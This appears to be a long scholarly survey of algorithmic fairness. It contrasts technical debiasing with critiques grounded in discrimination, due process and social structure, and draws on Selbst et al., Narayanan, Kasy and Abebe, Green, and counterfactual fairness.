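Intention matters less in an example that *Technology and Discrimination* (Wittkower, 2018) takes from the cultural critic Richard Dyer. Until fairly recently, manufacturers sold sticking plasters in a single "flesh-coloured" shade that matched pale skin. They offered several sizes because cuts vary, but did not allow for the variation in their customers' skin. The designers may never have thought about it, or they may have chosen the shade that would suit the most buyers. Either way, calling that shade "flesh-coloured"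 implied that dark skin was not the colour of flesh.

Wittkower defines a discriminatory technology as a way of getting something done that makes some human attributes unnoticeable and others conspicuous. People rarely notice a product that fits them, while those it doesn't fit often blame themselves. A woman who finds a standard hammer awkward may conclude that she is bad at carpentry, when in fact toolmakers designed the handle for men's hands. Wittkower also applies this very broad definition to pushchairs with handles too low for most men, so anyone using the definition needs another test to decide which misfits are serious.

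Photography is a weightier case. Until the 1990s, photo laboratories calibrated their printing equipment with the "Shirley card", a standard picture of a white woman, and Black people's faces often came out as dark patches with few visible features. This happened because of the customers manufacturers had in mind when they developed film and printing, not because the physics of light required it, and Kodak released a better film in 1995. Scholars use the term "social construction of technology" for the idea that social practices give a technology its form and meaning, which could have been different.

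In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) apply Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker's work on new technologies to fairness research. Pinch and Bijker found that different groups at first want different things from a new technology, and that the argument tends to end once an influential group considers its own problem solved. Computer scientists need definitions of fairness that they can put into reusable code and publish. If they settle on one, others may assume the problem of fairness is solved, although the people whom the systems score had little say in choosing the definition.

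### Decentring technology

Peña Gangadharan and Niklas go further and propose to "decenter" technology in discussions of discrimination. They accept that technical details matter, but point out that the same people often suffer from discrimination even as its techniques change.

Their framework comes from the political philosopher Nancy Fraser. In a just society, she argues, everyone can take part in social life as equals, and three kinds of injustice prevent this. Maldistribution is an unjust division of money and other resources, misrecognition is disrespect for a group's culture or status, and misrepresentation is exclusion from political decisions. In the invented city, wrongly stopping a payment is maldistribution, and the belief that immigrants are likely cheats is misrecognition. If many of the people under investigation cannot vote for the council that bought the program, that is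 misrepresentation. Equalising error rates would spread wrongful investigations more evenly, but it would not change the belief or the voting rules.

Peña Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed 30 representatives of 28 European civil society organisations between August 2017 and March 2018 to see whether campaigners already thought in this way. Participants in their four pilot interviews did not understand or identify with terms such as "algorithmic discrimination", so the researchers switched to more general questions about technology, data and discrimination.

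Groups working on poverty, human rights or the rights of particular minorities talked mostly about police violence, racist profiling and poor access to services. When they mentioned data, they seldom meant sophisticated software. Local police in Sweden had compiled a register of Roma that grew to cover people across the country. Britain's health service had agreed to share data with the Home Office, and many migrants avoided medical care because they feared surveillance. In Poland, an online enrolment form for kindergartens rejected children without a national identity number, so a migrant mother had to go in person and explain herself in broken Polish.

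Digital-rights and consumer groups, by contrast, defended everyone's privacy, mostly without reference to particular communities. One interviewee said that their organisation felt no "mandate to speak out against racism". These groups could also clash with equality groups over data collection. Equality groups often wanted governments to record ethnicity because they needed figures to prove unequal treatment, while digital-rights groups worried about what governments would do with the records.

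These interviews are good evidence of how professional campaigners saw the problem, but they cannot establish how much harm algorithms were doing. One interviewee thought that algorithmic discrimination might already be happening but said the organisation had too much other work. The organisation may have had its priorities right, or nobody may yet have shown it what the systems were doing to its members. Misrepresentation hardly came up. Peña Gangadharan and Niklas think this may be because they spoke to professional organisations and not to social movements.

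### Weaknesses shared with the law

Hoffmann argues that research on fair algorithms has inherited three weaknesses from US antidiscrimination law. One is a preoccupation with bad actors. The legal scholar Alan Freeman complained in 1978 that courts made victims identify a blameworthy person and prove that person had caused a particular harm, so courts did not address conditions with no single culprit, such as a long history of segregation. Engineers who look for bad data or a bad algorithm can make a similar mistake. In the invented city, they might trace the unequal error rates to caseworkers' labels, replace the labels and stop there, without asking why the office had distrusted immigrants for years.

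Another weakness is considering only one characteristic at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw showed in 1989 that Black women lost employment cases partly because courts compared them with Black men to test for racial discrimination and with white women to test for sex discrimination. An audit can fail in the same way. Suppose the city receives equal numbers of faultless applications from four groups and wrongly flags the following share of each group's.

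| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Immigrants | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Both origins | 15% | 15% | 15% |

Separate audits by origin and by sex find no difference, although immigrant women are twice as likely as native-born women to face a wrongful investigation. Computer scientists can deal with this particular problem by checking more combinations of traits, and Kearns and colleagues devised a method for checking very large numbers of them. Hoffmann considers that an improvement, but she takes Crenshaw's idea of intersectionality to be mainly about how institutions create and rank social categories, which checking more combinations would not reveal. She also objects that comparisons of disadvantage draw attention away from the groups that benefit.

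Finally, she objects that both lawyers and computer scientists concentrate on rights, opportunities and resources. They give less attention to the conditions that determine whether people can use them, or to a system's effects on people's dignity. Two people may have the same chance of being falsely accused, for instance, but the richer one is more likely to have the time and money to contest the accusation.

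Not everyone who takes the discrimination approach trusts discrimination law. Hoffmann limits her criticism to the United States and thinks the law's weaknesses can be overcome. Some European campaigners used data protection law to help show that Swedish police had discriminated against Roma. In *Targeted Ads*, Bui, Chang and McIlwain (2022) warn that legal institutions often fail communities of colour, but they also want legal remedies protected and extended.

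### Search engines and targeted advertising

Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* describes the kind of injury to dignity that Hoffmann has in mind. When Noble searched Google for "black girls", pornography appeared prominently in the results. She argues that such results come from an advertising business that people treat as a neutral source of public information. Google later changed the results for that search, but on Noble's account it left in place the commercial system that had produced them.

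In *Race After Technology*, Ruha Benjamin uses the phrase "the New Jim Code" for technologies that reproduce existing inequality but are promoted as more objective or progressive than what came before. The phrase refers to the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation in the American South. Her examples include reforms such as electronic ankle monitors, which officials may present as a humane alternative to jail but which also extend surveillance into people's homes. Benjamin argues that a reputation for neutrality is part of the danger because it makes the resulting inequality harder to challenge.

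In *Algorithmic discrimination*, Bui, McIlwain and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of argument to online advertising and call targeted advertisements "apparatuses designed to discriminate". Advertisers use patterns from a racially unequal past to decide who sees an opportunity, so the unequal exposure comes from the system working as intended. The earlier report by Bui and colleagues starts with a case that needed no algorithm. In 2016 a jury in Brooklyn found against Emigrant Mortgage, a lender that had marketed predatory home loans to Black and Latino homeowners between 1999 and 2008, partly through print media aimed at those communities. Online platforms let advertisers target people this way faster and in finer detail. According to the report, even after Facebook removed explicit racial categories, it sorted users into "affinity" groups based on their interests, which seemed to serve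 much the same purpose.

The phrase "designed to discriminate" combines two meanings of "discriminate", to draw distinctions and to treat people unjustly. All targeting draws distinctions, and some of it is harmless, such as advertising snow tyres to people in cold places. Showing that targeting is also unjust requires evidence that it steers housing, work or credit away from people because of a history of exclusion. Bui and colleagues try to show this by placing today's practices in that history and drawing on the experience of the people affected. If they are right, banning a few targeting options will not be enough, a point that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) also makes.

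### Five abstraction traps

The argument so far comes mainly from philosophers and social scientists. Selbst and colleagues include computer scientists who work on fairness, and they think most individual contributions to the field are excellent on their own terms. But they object to a habit of abstraction. Programmers learn to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore everything else, but fairness is a property of courts and workplaces as a whole. Selbst and colleagues describe five traps that follow from this habit.

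| Trap | The mistake | How it might happen in the invented city |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | Modelling only part of the system that has to be fair | The city tests the program's flags but not the inspectors' decisions |
| Portability | Moving a tool to a setting it was not made for | The city buys a model built for another country's benefit rules |
| Formalism | Taking a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness | Error rates are equal, but applicants cannot contest an accusation |
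| Ripple effect | Overlooking how a tool changes people's behaviour and values | Managers begin to judge caseworkers by the fraud they find |
| Solutionism | Assuming that the best remedy involves technology | Nobody considers clearer forms |

A hypothetical example shows why the framing trap matters. Suppose a tool recommends releasing 60 of 100 white defendants and 60 of 100 Black defendants before trial. The judge follows every recommendation except 12 of those to release Black defendants. The tool's recommendations are equal, but 60 white defendants are released and only 48 Black defendants are. A guarantee about the tool therefore can't establish whether the court treats both groups equally unless someone also studies the judge's decisions.

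Law provides examples of the formalism trap. An American employer who fires someone because of her race breaks the law, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The four-fifths rule is only the start of an inquiry into disparate impact. An employer can defend a test as job-related and necessary for the business, and a plaintiff can then point to an equally effective alternative that does less harm. A formula with only the 80 per cent threshold leaves out most of this argument.

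The ripple effect is harder to predict, though not entirely unpredictable. When two similar hospitals introduced CT scanners, the machines became a resource in an existing struggle between radiologists and technicians. Risk scores could change sentencing more subtly. Criminal law recognises at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence, but a score of dangerousness mainly serves one, which is preventing further crimes by locking offenders up. Judges who see these scores every day may gradually give that purpose more weight than the others.

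### What a debiasing policy leaves out

In *Beyond Debiasing* (2021), Balayn and Gürses made a similar case to European policymakers. They found that EU documents on AI relied heavily on cleaning up datasets and wrongly implied that a "debiased" dataset would guarantee a non-discriminatory system. For instance, a company may later adapt a model to another task and introduce biases that no check of the original data could have found.

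Their larger complaint is that if the law tells a company to remove bias but does not say what that means, the company decides what counts as discrimination and when it has done enough. Such a policy also treats the system as a finished product. It leaves out whether the task is worth doing, how the company treats the workers who produce its data, and how much a school or hospital will come to depend on a large technology firm. Some of these harms are hard to call discrimination. A hospital's dependence on a cloud provider may be a serious problem without being worse for one ethnic group than another, and a regulator would need different powers to deal with it.

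European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, commissioned the study, and Peña Gangadharan helped edit it. Such groups had mostly avoided the subject of racism in the interviews of 2017 and 2018, but at least part of the movement had changed its approach within a few years.

### Refusal, redesign and reparation

Advocates of the discrimination approach recommend several kinds of action, including refusal, where an institution declines to build a system or stops using it. Balayn and Gürses want governments to ban services that reproduce racist ideas about human biology and to let affected people trigger independent audits. Advocates also recommend changing the institution that uses the system. Some of the European campaigners, for example, wanted welfare staff with the time and experience to listen to claimants.

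Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang propose a more interventionist use of algorithms in *Algorithmic Reparation*. Reparation usually means that a wrongdoer makes amends to victims, as a state might for slavery or colonial rule. Davis and her co-authors extend the idea to injustices with no single culprit. They reject what they call "algorithmic idealism", the practice of treating everyone alike as though society already rewarded merit fairly. Instead, they want algorithms to direct resources to people whom institutions have systematically deprived.

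They rework the case of Amazon's résumé screener. Amazon had trained it on ten years of records from a mostly male workforce, and it lowered the scores of applicants who had attended women's colleges. The company removed gender from consideration, but the system kept finding proxies for it. Their reparative version would use gender openly, raise the scores of women, trans and non-binary applicants, and also take account of race, age and disability. If Amazon couldn't make that work, they say, it should not use machine learning for hiring. For COMPAS, they propose a higher threshold before a court treats a Black defendant as high-risk, and statistical adjustments for heavy policing in poor communities of colour.

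Some debiasing methods also use separate thresholds, with the same mathematics, but their goal is different. A debiaser in the invented city would stop once immigrants' false positive rate matched the 10 per cent rate for native-born applicants. A reparative threshold might lower it to 5 per cent, to make up for years of excessive investigation. Somebody would have to decide how large this compensation should be and when it should end. The compensation might also go to recent arrivals whom the office had never wronged, while families it had wronged would get nothing if they no longer claimed benefits.

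*Algorithmic Reparation* acknowledges that such measures would meet public opposition, and that some laws forbid institutions from collecting data on protected attributes or using those attributes in decisions. The law would therefore often have to change before institutions could adopt the proposal.

### Is correction insufficient, or harmful?

There is strong evidence that correcting a model is not enough. Even a perfectly balanced tool can lead to unequal treatment if a judge selectively overrides it, and retraining a model does not stop officials from conducting a cruel investigation. But careful advocates of debiasing already accept this, so the argument counts mainly against vendors and policymakers who present a corrected model as a complete remedy.

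Whether correcting a bias does harm depends heavily on what the institution does with the system. Wittkower reports that Polaroid made a camera for South Africa's apartheid government with a button that increased the flash by 42 per cent. The brighter flash corrected a racial bias in photography by producing recognisable identity photographs of Black citizens. This helped a racist state keep track of the people it oppressed. A more complete and accurate register of Swedish Roma would have been no improvement either. When a system provides something people need, such as a loan or medical treatment, greater accuracy for a neglected group will usually help its members. A welfare investigation falls in between, because families benefit from fewer false accusations even if the office remains hostile.

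In her foreword to Balayn and Gürses's *Beyond Debiasing*, Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights warns that a focus on debiasing may encourage wider use of discriminatory systems and make outcomes worse. This is plausible, since a certificate of fairness would help a vendor sell its product. But it is a prediction, and testing it would require comparing agencies that corrected their systems with similar agencies that did not. The related claim that fairness work diverts effort from reform needs the same kind of evidence. Balayn and Gürses themselves would keep debiasing for the narrow applications it suits.

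Even a correction that works can put people at risk, because a bias audit needs data on ethnicity, religion or disability, and an institution with a record of persecuting a group may misuse it. Balayn and Gürses therefore want firm limits on access to such data, which conflicts with the equality groups' request that governments collect more of it. Voluntary and anonymous surveys, which one of the campaigners supported, can measure inequality between groups without giving officials a list of names, but they may not contain what an auditor needs to test a particular model.

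### What an engineer or official can do

An engineer who accepts most of this may still have no obvious next step. The diagnosis covers colonial history, class and the power of technology companies, and she cannot abolish racism or rewrite a country's welfare policy.

*Rethinking Fairness* (Weinberg, 2022) unintentionally lends this objection some support. Weinberg surveyed 58 works, most of them critical of technical approaches to fairness, and found limits in many of the proposed remedies. Checklists rely on individual employees to push for change, and better documentation of datasets does not give anyone the power to stop their misuse. She also discusses a 2016 study by Goel and colleagues of New York's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched people in the street. The study found that the policy was racially discriminatory and that many stops lacked reasonable suspicion,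 and it proposed rules limiting officers to stops likely to uncover a weapon. Weinberg objects that this neglects the criminalisation of poverty and could help to legitimise policing. She may be right, but fewer baseless searches would matter to the people whom the police would otherwise have stopped, and if only a transformation of society counts as success, a police chief has no reason to choose the less harmful of two policies.

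Selbst and colleagues give the best answer. They agree that nobody can design for an entire society, but suggest drawing the boundary of a system around at least one technical and one social element. In the invented city, this could mean studying the program together with the inspectors, and measuring whom they visit as well as whom the program flags. The team could then add the targets that managers set for inspectors, if those influenced the visits. Selbst and colleagues also advise against building a system when people still contest what fairness means in that setting, or when a realistic model would need more information than anyone can obtain.

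Officials can do more than engineers, and many of the injustices in the European interviews had specific remedies. A ministry could let parents enrol a child in kindergarten without a national identity number, or end an agreement that gives immigration officers access to health data. A developer who works for a vendor can at least state which parts of the system her fairness test covers. If she documents that she tested the program's flags and not the inspectors' visits, the city will find it harder to pass off a test of the software as a test of the welfare office.

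## The case that both questions are too narrow

An audit of the invented city's program and a study of the welfare office's distrust of immigrants would each compare immigrants with native-born applicants, though in different ways. An applicant accused of fraud may also want to see the evidence and appeal to someone with the power to drop the case. Her claim to both would be just as strong if the office treated everyone equally badly.

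In his essay, Narayanan argues that calling an algorithm fair is a category error, meaning that it ascribes a property to the wrong sort of thing. He thinks only a whole decision-making system, including its officials, its rules and the people it judges, can be fair or unfair. He also finds discrimination too narrow a description of what such systems do wrong. The essay appears in *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli, 2026), which pairs it with one by the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell. Her view is similar to his. According to Brendan Shea's 2026 review of the book, Mitchell holds that fairness has no ideal definition and exists only within particular contexts.

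### A risk score with no racial disparity

Narayanan asks readers to imagine that ProPublica had found no racial disparity in COMPAS. Courts would still use it to help decide whom to jail before trial for crimes they might commit later, and defendants would still face a score that was hard to understand or challenge. Critics of such detention object that it fails to respect people as responsible agents who can choose to obey the law. Narayanan takes no side on whether it is ever legitimate, but people who looked only for a disparity would never have reached that debate.

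Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, whose work he cites, tried to work out how dangerous someone must be before jail is justified. They asked survey respondents whether they would rather be the victim of a given crime or spend a given time in jail. They concluded that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose that risk. Answers to hypothetical questions are a rough guide, and another survey might give a different threshold. But if the finding is even roughly right, a COMPAS score is not a good enough reason to jail anyone before trial, whatever its error rates.

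### Hiring tools that may not predict job performance

Some employers screen applicants with software that scores a recorded video interview, or with games that measure, for example, how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. Vendors advertise that these products have passed bias audits. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has allowed an independent audit of validity, meaning whether the scores predict how well people do the job. When German journalists tested one video tool, Retorio, in 2021, they got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding a bookshelf or a pair of glasses. Newer products may do better, but employers and applicants cannot know without independent tests.

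A lottery shows why a bias audit can miss this problem. An employer who draws 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men at random satisfies statistical parity. On average the draw also satisfies equalised odds, because every candidate has a 30 per cent chance of selection, whatever their sex or ability.

Narayanan thinks a useless tool does harm even if it treats all groups alike, because it demeans candidates by making them perform for a machine and guess which tricks will raise their scores. He and Sayash Kapoor suspect that employers don't care whether the tools work, because ordinary interviews also predict performance badly, and the software saves money and helps in court. If they are right about interviews, replacing the interviewer with a machine may make little difference to how accurately candidates are judged. The complaint then rests mainly on the indignity, which is harder to measure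 and may not be felt by some applicants.

### Three root causes

Narayanan gives three reasons why so few algorithmic harms have been adequately remedied. One is that the institution itself is broken. Hiring software can hide that a company doesn't know how to choose staff, and correcting the software's bias is then "a bandage for a bandage." Repairing the institution takes a dedicated movement, such as the one for criminal justice reform, and he thinks such movements have a mixed record.

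Another cause is a lack of the protections of due process, which are an explanation of the decision, a chance to correct the facts and an appeal. Agencies have often used automated systems to accuse people of welfare fraud based on flawed data, with no opportunity to appeal. A scandal over such accusations brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Agencies and vendors resist these protections because providing them requires staff, and saving on staff was a main reason to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly seen vendors promise full automation and then, once errors appear, point to fine print that requires a human to make the final decision.

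The remaining cause is political disagreement that research cannot settle. In 2016 Amazon offered free same-day delivery in neighbourhoods it said it had chosen for cost and efficiency. An investigation found that a Black resident's chance of living in a qualifying neighbourhood was less than half that of a white resident. Narayanan considers the result unjust because it perpetuates the effects of segregation. But someone has to decide how large a disparity is acceptable and how much of the country's history a retailer must make up for. Researchers can devise a fairness definition to support almost any answer. Narayanan wants the public to decide, and faults fairness researchers for doing so little to change public opinion.

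Relying on public opinion is awkward when the people harmed are an unpopular minority. Legal rights can protect them even while campaigners are failing to persuade the public. The judges in *Griggs* applied a statute that Congress had passed, but they did not ask whether North Carolina's voters approved of extending it to neutral tests.

### Algorithmic bureaucracies

Narayanan proposes that researchers study "algorithmic bureaucracies", organisations in which people and software make decisions together. He uses "bureaucracy" to mean any hierarchy, public or private, in which senior officials make policies and front-line staff apply them. Many technologists imagine that officials state their goals, find the policy that best achieves them, and then have staff carry it out faithfully. In this picture, machine learning seems able to do everything except set the goals.

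The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1959 that officials cannot rank liberty against security in the abstract, and that they find out what they value by choosing between particular policies. But a learning algorithm needs a stated objective before it can begin. If officials can't supply one, the developers may choose whichever objective is technically convenient. Narayanan sees something similar in organ transplants, where algorithms have given more weight to the total benefit from the available organs than to other moral considerations, with little public debate.

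Front-line staff also shape the result. After Kentucky introduced a risk assessment for defendants awaiting trial, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed their bail decisions more than judges in racially mixed urban areas. Within any one county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. Neither an audit of the score nor a search for judges who treated Black and white defendants differently would have revealed this disparity.

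The choice of what to study affects the remedy. The communications scholar Mike Ananny served on a University of Southern California task force that examined software for detecting cheating in remote exams. As Johnson (2023) recounts in *Getting Beyond 'Minimizing Harms' of Algorithmic Systems*, the software made more errors on students with darker skin. The task force could blame the model, which the vendor might correct. But the software was also designed as if every student had a quiet room, lecturers accepted its flags uncritically, and the university relied on large classes with few staff. More teachers and a different kind of exam might have removed the need for the software.

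Narayanan proposes a research programme that has produced few results so far. He wants researchers, for example, to compare spending on better predictions with spending on wider access to a service, and to count the cost of appeals. He also warns that opponents of regulation have long exploited cost–benefit analysis, because the costs of a rule are often easier to count than its benefits.

### The decision-maker's goal and people's welfare

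Many fairness metrics accept the decision-maker's goal and ask only whether it applies equally to everyone. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, show the consequences with two variables. M, for "merit", is what the decision-maker cares about, such as a worker's productivity. Y is what the person cares about, such as income. Let W be 1 if an employer hires an applicant and 0 if not. The employer chooses whom to hire in order to maximise

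E[W × (M − c)]

where c is the cost of hiring someone and E is the average over all applicants. Suppose M is either 1 or 0, c lies between them, and the employer can predict M perfectly. It then hires everyone with M = 1 and nobody else. Every recruit from every group is productive, so predictive parity holds automatically, however unequal the schooling that made some people productive. Equalised odds holds too, though statistical parity need not, because it makes no reference to merit. Y does not appear in the formula at all.

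In one of their examples, half the population belongs to a disadvantaged group, and half of each group is productive. People in the advantaged group start with an income of 1 and the others with 0, and a job adds 1. At first a subsidy makes it profitable for the employer to hire everyone in the disadvantaged group, but then the subsidy ends.

| | Income with the subsidy | Income without it |
|---|---|---|
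| Advantaged, productive | 2 | 2 |
| Advantaged, unproductive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, productive | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged, unproductive | 1 | 0 |

Under the subsidy, all the advantaged recruits are productive but only half of the disadvantaged ones are, which violates predictive parity. Ending the subsidy produces perfect parity but doubles the gap between the groups' average incomes, from 0.5 to 1. The example leaves out who pays for the subsidy, but it proves that a decision can become fairer by a standard metric while incomes become more unequal.

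Kasy and Abebe also ran simulations with the COMPAS data, comparing the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowers every Black defendant's score by a point and raises every white defendant's by a point, and the other predicts reoffending perfectly.

| | PPV, Black / white | Average days in jail, Black / white | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted scores | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 12.2 |
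| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 23.5 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 23.0 |

Predictive parity improves from each row to the next. The racial gap in jail time nearly doubles between the first two rows and then hardly changes, although perfect prediction more than doubles the spread of jail times among all defendants. The estimates assume that nothing missing from the data influenced both the scores and the time in jail, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption. The adjusted scores are also a doubtful model for reform, because they narrow the gap mostly by lengthening white defendants' time in jail by about seven days, while shortening Black defendants' time by only about four.

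Kasy and Abebe would therefore ask who chooses the objective, and who owns the data and controls the algorithm. They suggest inferring from a decision how much weight it implicitly gives each person's welfare. If helping someone costs c and improves their outcome by b, an institution that refuses to help is acting as if their welfare had a weight below c / b. Suppose a translator would cost the invented city €100 per family and save each family €400 in wrongly stopped payments. By refusing to hire one, the city acts as if a euro for the family were worth less than 25 cents of its own money. This does not show anyone's motives, since the council may not know about the €400.

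The decision-maker's goal need not conflict with people's welfare. *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality* (2021) considers decision-makers whose objective is to reduce inequality or improve welfare. A school board might fit that description better than an employer.

### Green's substantive fairness

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) tries to give fairness metrics a limited place within a broader inquiry. He calls an analysis "formal" if it covers only a single decision, and "substantive" if it also covers the social conditions before the decision and the consequences after it.

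In his procedure, reformers first ask whether disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If both answers are no, ordinary metrics are enough. Otherwise, reformers should look for ways to reduce the disparities before anyone makes a decision (his "relational response") or to reduce the harm to people who are judged unfavourably (his "structural response"). They should do this before asking whether an algorithm could help.

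For pretrial detention, the relational response includes better access to education, welfare and affordable housing, all of which research has linked to lower crime. The structural response includes detaining fewer people. Green reports that several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms might have a supporting role, such as helping states clear old criminal records.

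The word "escaping" in Green's title is too strong, because Chouldechova's theorem still applies wherever base rates differ and predictions are imperfect, and Green accepts the mathematics. His reforms would narrow the difference in base rates or make the errors less damaging. That would be a real gain, but it may take many years. He also expects disagreement at the first step, because supporters of formal fairness tend to answer no to both questions, even about pretrial detention. He wants disadvantaged communities to have a significant say in the answers.

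Green combines the debiasing and discrimination approaches, but his first step concerns only hierarchy. If employers made applicants for every kind of job play a useless balloon game, and no group did worse than another, the answer to both questions in that step could be no. The next step is a formal fairness test, which the game, like the lottery, could pass.

### Whether fairness work delays reform

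Powles and Nissenbaum argued in a 2018 essay that work on bias diverts effort from reform, which is a more serious charge than narrowness. Green cites them to support his view that companies and politicians benefit from formal fairness because it lets them embrace "fairness" without major political or economic concessions. Narayanan sees signs of this among hiring vendors, which won good publicity from bias audits while avoiding any scrutiny of validity. But he doesn't know whether fairness work makes injustice worse or merely fails to reduce it, and he concedes that the claim that it forestalls deeper reforms is "hard to test empirically".

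Abebe and colleagues, responding to critics including Powles and Nissenbaum, argue that computing research can bring an old injustice to public notice. Their main example is Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality*, a book about poverty that probably found more readers because it was also about algorithms. One of the systems Eubanks describes ranks homeless people in Los Angeles for scarce housing. The city drew on that system for a strategy report in January 2016, and funding for low-income housing and homelessness services later increased. This does not prove that better data caused the increase, but measurement did not prevent reform in this case.

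Technical expertise can also help stop a system. The US immigration enforcement agency once planned to use an algorithm to judge whether visa applicants would become "positively contributing" members of society. A group of computing scholars told the agency that no computational method could assess this reliably, and the agency later abandoned the plan.

Abebe and colleagues admit that a technical focus can draw political support away from other remedies. They quote the sociologist Kevin Haggerty, who noticed that opponents of surveillance cameras kept arguing that the cameras did not work. That argument gives people a reason to build better cameras. Narayanan's objection to hiring tools has the same weakness. If the only complaint about a video interview is that it cannot predict job performance, a vendor can respond with a model that does, and applicants will still have to perform for a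 machine.

### Useless tools and low-paid workers

Employers use these games and video interviews mostly to hire for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the psychologists and engineers who build them. Narayanan calls this a discriminatory effect, and observes that fairness definitions do not capture it because each usually applies to a single system. A researcher could still measure the effect by surveying many employers and counting how often applicants at each level of pay have to use such a tool.

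The discrimination approach can account for much of this case. Employers are using a demeaning procedure only on people who have little power to refuse it, and the pattern may follow race and sex as well as class. Low income is usually not a protected attribute, so a court might find nothing unlawful, but the approach was never limited to what courts recognise. Selbst and colleagues had already pointed out that equal error rates do not show whether people can contest an accusation.

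Part of the harm would remain, however, even if the group disadvantage disappeared. If employers made everyone play the balloon game, including the engineers, no group would be singled out, but more people would suffer the indignity of a pointless test. Now suppose employers used a valid and courteous test, with a right of appeal, but required only immigrants to take it. This would plainly be discrimination, even though most of Narayanan's objections to the hiring tools would no longer apply.

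Discrimination and a lack of procedural protections often occur together. Narayanan uses the Dutch benefits scandal to illustrate the lack of protections, while Amnesty International presents it as a case of xenophobia. A working appeals process would have helped any family the authorities wrongly accused, but it would not have changed which families they suspected.

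## Whether race and gender can be treated as attributes of a person

Most tests of fairness start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact about them, including their group. In the invented city, the group column is called "origin", every applicant is listed as "immigrant" or "native-born", and the software handles this entry exactly like income or number of children. Many scholars who take the discrimination approach think this format misrepresents race and gender. If they are right, it also misrepresents what it means to treat someone worse because of their race or gender.

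### Changing one entry

The simplest test is to change an applicant's origin from "immigrant" to "native-born", leave the rest of the file unchanged and run the city's program again. But a program with no origin column always passes this test, even if it relies heavily on postcode.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a more demanding test. A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. Their test asks whether a person would have received the same prediction if they had belonged to another group, and if everything that depends on group membership had changed accordingly. This requires a causal model, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and an equation for each effect. One of their examples concerns car insurance:

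race (A) → red car (X) ← aggressive driving (U) → accidents (Y)

Suppose members of one racial group are more likely to drive red cars, but are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. Aggressive drivers also prefer red, and an insurer can see a car's colour but not its driver's aggression. Colour therefore helps to predict accidents, but an insurer that charges extra for red cars will overcharge this group.

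A prediction Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every other group a′,

P(Ŷ[A←a] = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ[A←a′] = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides concern a person in group a with features x. The left side is the probability of predicting y for the person as they are. The right side is the probability of predicting y after the modeller switches the group to a′ and recalculates everything that depends on it, but keeps background factors such as aggression (U) unchanged.

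Suppose the insurer measures liking for red cars in points, and that X = U + 2 for the group that favours red and X = U for everyone else. A driver from that group has X = 5, so the insurer infers that U = 3. If it switches the driver's group, X falls to 3. A premium of €100 per point of X would drop from €500 to €300, so it is unfair. A premium of €100 per point of U would stay at €300. The insurer needs to know the driver's race to work out U, so a ban on using race would rule out the fair premium.

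Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They assumed that entrance test scores, earlier grades and first-year grades all depend on race, sex and an unobserved quality they called "knowledge", and they predicted first-year grades from knowledge alone. The typical error was 0.929, about 6 per cent higher than the 0.873 obtained with all the data. That is a small loss of accuracy, but the model is built on the assumption that knowledge has the same distribution in every group. If worse schools had left some students knowing less, the model would count the difference as a distortion in their scores. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that even experiments generally cannot falsify such assumptions, and they recommend treating these models as provisional.

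### What would stay the same?

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose causal models Kusner and colleagues use, also has a counterfactual account of discrimination. According to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019), he supports it with a US court's question of whether the employer would have done the same "had the employee been of a different race" and everything else been equal.

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, the legal scholar and sociologist Kohler-Hausmann (2019) doubts that "everything else" can be equal. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, puts on white make-up to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man. The sketch looks like a perfect experiment because the same man appears first as Black and then as white.

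Statisticians had long hesitated to call race a cause, because nobody can give an adult a new race and because schooling, speech and income all come after it. Kohler-Hausmann thinks researchers can often get round these practical limits, but she objects because of what race is. She starts from the view, common among social scientists, that race is a social construction. Slavery, colonisation, segregated schools and housing, and unequal access to jobs produced the categories "Black" and "white" and made certain physical features important. On this view, race consists of these social relations, and skin colour is a sign of someone's place in them.

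Changing only the outward sign of race in a model changes a person's appearance without changing their race. To change the social relations as well, a modeller has to alter the person's neighbourhood, schooling and treatment by other people, which leaves little to hold fixed. In the law school example, "knowledge" would have to mean whatever a student knows apart from any influence of a racially unequal education, and it is hard to say what that would be.

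Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) argue in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* that fairness researchers who record race as a fixed personal trait play down the structural causes of unfairness. They describe race as relational and as a property of institutions and larger structures.

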